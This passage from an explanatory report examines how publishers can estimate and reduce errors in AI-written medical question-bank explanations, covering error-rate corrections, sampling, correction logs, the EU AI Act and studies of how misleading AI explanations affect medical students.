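Reviewers who reread a sample will miss some errors, so the error rate they measure will be too low. If 5% of the explanations are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they will report 3%. Dividing 3% by 0.6 gives the correct rate. When reviewers find no errors in a sample, the upper bound on the error rate needs the same correction. If they catch only half of the serious errors and find none in 219 explanations, the upper bound is 2.7%, or nearly 500 explanations.

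False alarms push the measured rate the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which accounts for both:

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If an automatic checker with 39% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3.1% of statements, the formula gives a true error rate of 3%. But if the specificity is actually 97%, the true rate is only 0.3%, and if it is 99%, the true rate is 5.5%. When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a one-point mistake about specificity changes the estimate substantially. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become much less reliable as the judge gets worse. The simplest solution is to have a specialist check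 every flag in the sample, which removes most false alarms and leaves only the missed errors to correct for.

If a check finds no errors because it doesn't work, adjusting its count can't show how many errors remain. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate did not fail any of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220, an AI judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate didn't use these notes and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules. A publisher can test for this problem by putting explanations with known errors through the whole process and checking whether the software holds them back.

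### Estimating what the reviewers missed

A publisher can also plant known errors to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) explains that people who plant errors tend to choose simple ones. In software testing, this method has predicted the number of remaining easy errors well but the number of hard ones badly.

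Aurigemma and Panko's experiment suggests that tests with planted errors overstate the performance of automatic checks more than that of people. In an earlier study, some error-flagging programs had caught 80% or more of the errors planted in a spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko tried two other programs on 97 errors that students had made by accident, and the programs were almost useless. People found about the same share of the accidental errors as people in other studies had found of planted ones. A publisher could plant mistakes that a model had made in earlier drafts, but these would include only mistakes that somebody had already found.

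Two independent readings avoid planting altogether. The mathematician George Pólya suggested the method for proofreading, as Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, recounts. Suppose reader A finds 24 errors, reader B finds 20, and 12 of these are the same. B found half of A's errors, so B probably found about half of all errors, which makes 40 in total. Together, the readers found 32, so about 8 remain. With *a* and *b* for the two readers' finds and *c* for those they share, Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the general formulas:

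$$\text{total} \approx \frac{ab}{c}, \qquad \text{missed by both} \approx \frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}$$

The publisher has to record who found which error, because the formulas need *c*, the number of errors both readers found. The Polish validation had two readers for each explanation, but Kaczmarek and colleagues do not report how many explanations both readers scored low, so nobody can apply the method to their results. The method also fails if the readers find no errors in common, as Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* points out, and this can easily happen when there are very few errors.

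A more serious problem is that the method assumes all errors are equally easy to find. When they are not, it underestimates how many remain, according to Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*. Two readers may agree on nearly everything they find because they are both finding the easy errors. For example, if there are 40 errors, half easy and half hard, and the detection rates are the same as before, each reader finds about 20, and about 16 of those are found by both. The formula then gives an estimate of one remaining error, when there are actually about 16.

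A publisher should therefore treat this estimate as a minimum. To get a better one, it could have a specialist spend much more time on a small part of the sample, checking every statement against the literature.

### Reading everything or reading the riskiest part

Reading all 17,843 explanations at nine minutes each takes about 2,700 hours. If 892 are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 357 wrong explanations remain, or 2%. If the publisher can identify the riskiest fifth of the collection, and that fifth contains half of the errors, reading only that part takes about 535 hours and leaves 624 wrong explanations, or 3.5%. The reviewers find one error every two hours in the risky part, compared with one every eight hours in the rest.

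Reading the riskiest explanations first is sensible, but stopping there leaves many errors. If students will use the collection for years, the other 2,100 hours of reading may well be worth paying for.

Useful warning signs include a shortage of relevant passages, a model's answer that differs from the answer key, conflicting results from two checkers, and repeated flags on the same statement. Masimov and colleagues ran their cardiology checker with four search methods. When it flagged a statement with all four methods, the flag was right 56% of the time, compared with 26% when it flagged the statement with only one.

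The publisher also needs to read a random sample of the explanations without warning signs, or it will never find out whether the signs work. The results then need weighting, because the risky explanations make up more of the reading than of the collection. Masimov and colleagues had a doctor read all 11 disputed statements from a set of 300, but only 89 of the 289 undisputed ones. Three of the disputed statements and two of the others were wrong. That is 5% of the 100 statements the doctor read, but the estimate for the whole set is

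$$\frac{289}{300} \times \frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300} \times \frac{3}{11} \approx 3.2\%$$

**Sampling by specialty** matters because one specialty can have many errors even when the overall result is good. If a fifth of the explanations in a specialty were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no errors 11% of the time. Reading 60 from each of the 46 specialties would take roughly 410 hours. If the reviewers found no errors in a specialty's sample, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 5%. A publisher without that much time could start with the narrow specialties, where the Polish team suspected that its library had the least material.

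A random sample is enough for less serious errors, such as a wrong date in the history of a disease, but dangerous errors need a different approach. To show that fewer than one explanation in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, reviewers would have to read 3,000 randomly chosen explanations, which takes 450 hours, and find no dangerous errors. In the same time, they could read 3,000 explanations that mention a dose, an emergency treatment or a reason not to give a drug, and remove the dangerous errors they find as well as count them.

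The final sample should come from the text that students will see, because corrections can introduce new errors, as they did in the cardiology study. A sample taken before the last round of editing would miss those errors.

### Error reports after release

Students will report some of the remaining errors, but probably only a small share. Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for learning statistics and programmed it to make certain errors (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025). The 177 participants had an online textbook, web search and a report button under every answer, and they received a small payment for reporting problems. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Some saw no reason to check an answer that didn't conflict with what they already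 believed. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors.

If each student had an independent 15% chance of reporting a given error, an average of about six would read it before anyone reported it. After ten readers, about one error in five would still be unreported. Question banks rarely pay for reports, so the real chance may be lower. At 1%, an average of 99 students would read the error before anyone reported it, and a narrow specialty may not have that many candidates in a year. A low number of reports is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is correct.

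A report is still valuable because it identifies an error that got past every check. The publisher could handle it in five steps.

1. Hide the explanation if the reported error could be serious.
2. Have a specialist compare the statement with a current source.
3. Search for the same error in other explanations, especially those that cite the same passage.
4. Correct the text and have a second person check the correction.
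5. Record the old and new wording, the source, the severity, the dates and the check that should have caught the error.

The log's last entry would show the publisher which check to improve. The publisher could also use the log to estimate what share of errors students report. If a later review of released explanations found 20 errors and students had reported three of them, that share would be about 15%. A public version of the log could resemble the change log of the Polish institute that tests machine operators, with the reason for each change added.

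Students who have already read the explanation also need to know about the correction. SuperMemo shows an item less often as a student learns it, so somebody who knows the wrong version well might not see the new one for months. The app keeps each student's full history of grades, so it should be able to identify everyone who has answered the item. It could send them a short notice with the old statement, the correct one and the source, then schedule the item again within a few days.

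### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act probably does not require such records for practice explanations, which only help students learn. The Act imposes duties such as record-keeping and human oversight on high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this to evaluation that counts towards a final grade, qualification or similar decision. They exclude feedback during a course, as well as study tools that students choose for themselves, unless these tools lead to a recognised credential.

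This could change if a medical school used the practice results for grading. The European Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that writes progress reports for students. If teachers also use the reports to decide grades, the system is high-risk, even though it mainly gives feedback. A publisher whose software scores students should find out what schools do with the scores.

Checking the questions in a real exam is a separate case. Under the draft, a tool that looks for errors and ambiguous wording in a teacher's exam belongs to the education category but is exempt if the teacher makes the final decisions. A company that relies on such an exemption must document why the tool is not high-risk before releasing it, under the provision quoted in EdLaw's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. This documentation does not have to include an error rate.

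The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. The Act's high-risk rules for education will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

Other laws and a school's own rules may require more, and a medical school can set conditions when it buys access to a question bank. *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS in medical education* advises medical educators on review before release. A contract could add a requirement that the publisher report the number of serious errors in a random sample of finished explanations, along with the sample size and an estimate of what the reviewers missed. It could also require the publisher to share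 its correction log and notify students within a fixed number of days.

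## What does a wrong explanation do to a student?

In experiments, a convincing wrong explanation leads many medical students to the wrong answer and leaves them as confident as a correct explanation would. These experiments measured students' beliefs within minutes of reading, and they used explanations that supported a wrong option. Many faulty explanations in a question bank instead support the right option but include a false statement in the reasoning. There is little direct evidence of how such a statement affects a student months later.

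### The trial with 111 students

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but not started their main clinical rotations. They all answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-written ones, and the third saw misleading ones of similar length. The misleading explanations often drew false conclusions from accurate facts, according to Solan's (2026) news report on the trial, *Study*.

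| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading text promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

The two-point gain from correct explanations could easily be due to chance. Misleading explanations cut the odds of a correct answer to about 0.36 times what they were with no explanation.

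The scores understate how closely students followed the misleading text. Out of 100 answers in that group, 91 were wrong and about 64 matched the option the text promoted. Without explanations, about 20 in 100 matched it. The text moved roughly 44 answers in 100 to that option, of which only 12 would otherwise have been correct and 32 would have been wrong anyway. Some texts were far more persuasive than others. On the questions with the most persuasive texts, 82% of students chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation. On the questions with less persuasive texts, 42% chose it, compared with 23% without an explanation.

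Students who read correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident either way. Students look things up when they doubt an answer, so the misled students had little reason to check their wrong answers more than their right ones.

If each question had five options, students who read a correct explanation did hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. This is surprising, because students who read a misleading text chose the option it supported 64% of the time. One possible reason is that the misleading texts supported a particular option, while the correct ones discussed the case without giving away the answer. A question bank's explanation always names the right option, so the finding that correct explanations don't help probably doesn't apply there. In the experiment with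 64 medical students described in the first section, explanations improved scores on new questions.

Solan lists two further limits. The explanations were either fully correct or fully wrong, which may exaggerate the effect of ordinary AI errors, and all the students were juniors from one place. The students also saw the explanation before they answered, a limit that Solan doesn't list but a publisher should consider.

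### Does answering first protect students?

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), students answered before seeing the AI's advice, which is closer to how a question bank works. The 257 participants, Chinese medical students in their clinical years, each answered 15 questions about which drug to prescribe, taken from a bank used for medical courses and practitioner exams. For each question, they divided 100 points among five options according to how likely each seemed, then divided the points again after seeing GPT-4o's recommendation. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's explanation. The model had answered 73% of the bank correctly, and its wrong recommendations were real errors rather than planted ones.

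| Average points on the right option at the end | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o was right | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o was right, student was wrong at first | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o was wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o was wrong, student was right at first | 35.7 | 21.3 |

Answering first did not protect these students. Those who had started with the right answer gave it only 36 points after a wrong recommendation, and 21 if the recommendation came with an explanation. Students who correctly answer a question with a wrong answer key are in a similar position, because the software marks their answer wrong and explains why. The effect could be even stronger in a question bank, where students see what looks like the official answer rather than just a recommendation.

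The explanations also made students more confident when GPT-4o was wrong. Measured by how concentrated their points were, the increase was roughly equivalent to going from 91 to 94 points on a single option.

Half of the students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the probabilities made the explanations more harmful, because students lost 6.6 points from a wrong explanation with probabilities and only 3.1 without them. But the students who saw probabilities and an explanation ended with more points on the right option when GPT-4o was wrong (11.6 compared with 7.3) and fewer when it was right (91.7 compared with 95.6). A fairer conclusion seems to be that stating the uncertainty made students follow GPT-4o a little less in both cases.

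### Laypeople, students and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the Columbia preprint discussed in the section on human reviewers, compared people with different levels of training. In it, 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI system classified ten of the 12 correctly. When a language model explained the system's prediction, the laypeople's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points if the prediction was right and fell by 21.1 if it was wrong.

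Most of that harm came from the wrong prediction itself. Without an explanation, a right prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.6. The explanation accounts for the rest of the harm, an amount similar to what Khanna and colleagues found.

| Added effect of the explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | +6.3 | −4.9 |
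| Laypeople (Xu and colleagues) | +4.8 | −6.5 |

When errors are rare, the good explanations easily outweigh the bad ones on average. If 2% of a publisher's explanations argued for a wrong answer, and the effects were the same as for the medical students, the average gain would still be

$$0.98 \times 6.3 - 0.02 \times 4.9 \approx 6.1$$

points out of a possible 6.3. An average treats all errors as equally serious, though, and a wrong dose can matter far more than a lost mark. The errors also add up. A student who does 2,666 practice questions, the average in the American survey cited earlier, would read about 53 wrong explanations at an error rate of 2%.

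Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found the AI's explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. One explanation in the study supported a wrong prediction of melanoma on the grounds that the two halves of the mole did not match. The reviewers of the Polish system noticed that its explanations became vague when the search found few relevant passages. If students react as the laypeople did, the explanations with the weakest sources could be among the most convincing.

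The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since a physician can compare the AI's reasoning with a diagnosis already in mind. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong predictions could not have lowered their accuracy much.

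A comparison with 320 medical students avoids part of this problem, because the students did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students. Xu and colleagues define deferential participants as those who gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. Someone who couldn't recognise the diseases would also fit that definition, so the difference partly reflects knowledge. Whether students deferred or lacked knowledge may not matter much in practice. As Xu told Columbia University, an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced reader the explanation may become part of the evidence.

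Students also seem unable to tell which advice has helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank the possible diagnoses for one case before and after using an AI chatbot. All had just heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the unchanged students did. Students who started with the least accurate rankings gained most. Part of that gain may have come from thinking about the case a second time, which tends to help people who did badly at first.

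### The right answer for a wrong reason

All these experiments scored students on the case in front of them, so they could not detect a false belief that affects only later cases. Suppose the explanation of the chest-pain item from the first section correctly says that the man needs a second troponin test, but wrongly adds that troponin returns to normal within a day of a heart attack. A student who chose B sees the answer confirmed and has no reason to doubt the rest. The error would show only in a later question, such as one about a woman who had chest pain two days ago. The student might decide that a troponin test is pointless because her level would already have fallen.

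Students may absorb a false detail beside a right answer more easily than a wrong key. Students who know the right answer can see that the key is wrong, and some of them will complain. But students often know nothing about the detail that would make them doubt it. This is an inference, since none of the experiments included such details, but it fits the statistics chatbot study described earlier, in which some participants saw no reason to check an answer that agreed with what they believed.

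### How long could an error last?

There is some evidence that people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 university students classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI label above each picture suggested an answer, which was always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and always right for the others. The researchers then told the students that the AI had been switched off and had them continue alone.

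Students who had received no warning about the AI's errors now misclassified 19% of the samples with 40% dark cells, but only 3% of those with 60% dark cells, which should be equally easy. So they still repeated the AI's mistake some of the time, although they could see the cells for themselves. But this was within one session, and the mistake concerned a visual rule, not a medical fact.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) summarises a large body of research showing that people often go on relying on false information after a clear and credible correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the paper's own experiments, American adults read a misleading article about economics by ChatGPT. A correction afterwards reduced the article's influence on their reasoning, but removed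 it completely only when they had also read beforehand why AI-written text can mislead.

A medical fact may be easier to correct than an economic argument, because it has less to do with a reader's politics and a guideline can settle it. Still, the findings support telling students what was wrong and why, as in the notice proposed in the previous section. If the publisher only replaces the text, a student may not notice the change.

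Spaced repetition software asks for the same answer repeatedly because people remember better what they practise recalling. We can infer that this should work for wrong answers as well as right ones. If an item's answer key is wrong, an app like SuperMemo treats the correct answer as a failure and brings the item back sooner. The student then practises the wrong answer until the chance of recalling it stays around 90%.

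When the key is correct but its explanation contains a false statement, the student doesn't have to recall the statement and may only reread it. If the first review interval is four days and each later interval is twice as long, the item returns on days 4, 12, 28, 60, 124 and 252. A student who reads the explanation every time could therefore read the false statement seven times in a year, including the first reading. Someone who stops reading the explanation once it makes sense, as about half of the interviewed first-year students did, may see the statement only once and will probably miss the correction too.

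On the same schedule, if the publisher corrects the explanation on day 130, this student won't see the new text until day 252, four months later, and may have taken the exam by then. Repetition could also help, because each review gives the student another chance to notice that the explanation contradicts something they have learned since. Whether students notice is an open question.

### Can students be the last check?

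Some publishers tell students to verify what the AI writes, but the reading times in the first section suggest that few do.

Thomas Thesen and Soo Hwan Park built NeuroBot TA, a chatbot that uses RAG to answer from selected sources, for a neuroscience and neurology course at Dartmouth's medical school. They followed 190 medical students who used it, according to C4TBH's summary of the research, *AI can deliver personalized learning at scale study shows*. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) reports that the students overwhelmingly trusted NeuroBot TA's curated knowledge more than general chatbots. That preference is reasonable, but students can trust the sources without checking them. A software vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *A generative AI teaching assistant for personalized learning in medical education*, adds that students used the chatbot especially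 around exams and after hours. They probably have the least time to check a source just before an exam, and after hours there may be no teacher to ask.

Students who do check may not recognise an error. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with 56% accuracy even after specific training. That is close to the 55% overall accuracy of the Chinese trainees described in the section on human reviewers.

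Warning students that the AI made mistakes reduced their errors in Vicente and Matute's experiment. Before the task, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. While the AI was giving advice, the three groups made errors on 13%, 20% and 29% of the samples it had mislabelled, respectively. The only significant difference was between students who read the 20% warning and those who read neither statement, in the second half of the advised trials. By then, the students who read neither had started to follow the AI more often. The warning did not make students reject correct advice.

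In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In a third, people who had both a warning and AI advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

A warning was easy to act on in that task because anyone could compare the label with the cells. A student who reads a false sentence about troponin has at most a link on the screen to check it against. In a situation more like this, Spearing and colleagues put ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes after the misleading article, and it had no significant effect on readers' reasoning. A longer explanation of how AI text can go wrong, placed before the article, reduced people's general trust in AI but not the article's influence.

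A publisher who wants a warning to work should therefore probably show it before the explanation and make it specific, for example by marking a statement the system found no source for. An accurate general warning could even backfire in a question bank with few errors, because many students would find "About 2% of these explanations contain an error" reassuring.

Supervised practice might teach students to be more critical. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares the trial by Teng and colleagues with a 12-month study by Xin and colleagues, in which 372 senior medical students used AI tools under experienced clinicians. Greater use predicted higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. Both scores were self-reported, so they do not show that the students caught more errors.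 Students using a question bank also have no supervisor unless a teacher goes through the explanations with the class.

### A label that says "verified"

A "verified" label could make students check even less. The closest evidence is from a study by Spearing and colleagues. Before the misleading article, some readers saw a passage about the strengths of AI and the safeguards of AI companies. The passage did not raise their trust in AI or their reliance on the article. But a label saying that somebody has checked this particular explanation is quite different from general praise for AI. It might well affect students, since those at Dartmouth cared where their tutor's answers came from.

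It may also make little difference, because the students whom Fisher and colleagues interviewed already trusted question banks and had little guard to lower.

The greater risk is that students misunderstand the label. The Polish team calls its explanations "validated" but reports that reviewers rated only a small sample. A student who sees that word beside an explanation will probably assume that a doctor has read it. A label could instead state who checked the explanation, how and when, for instance that a cardiologist confirmed the answer and compared every statement with its source in March 2026. The label should also state when only software has checked the text.
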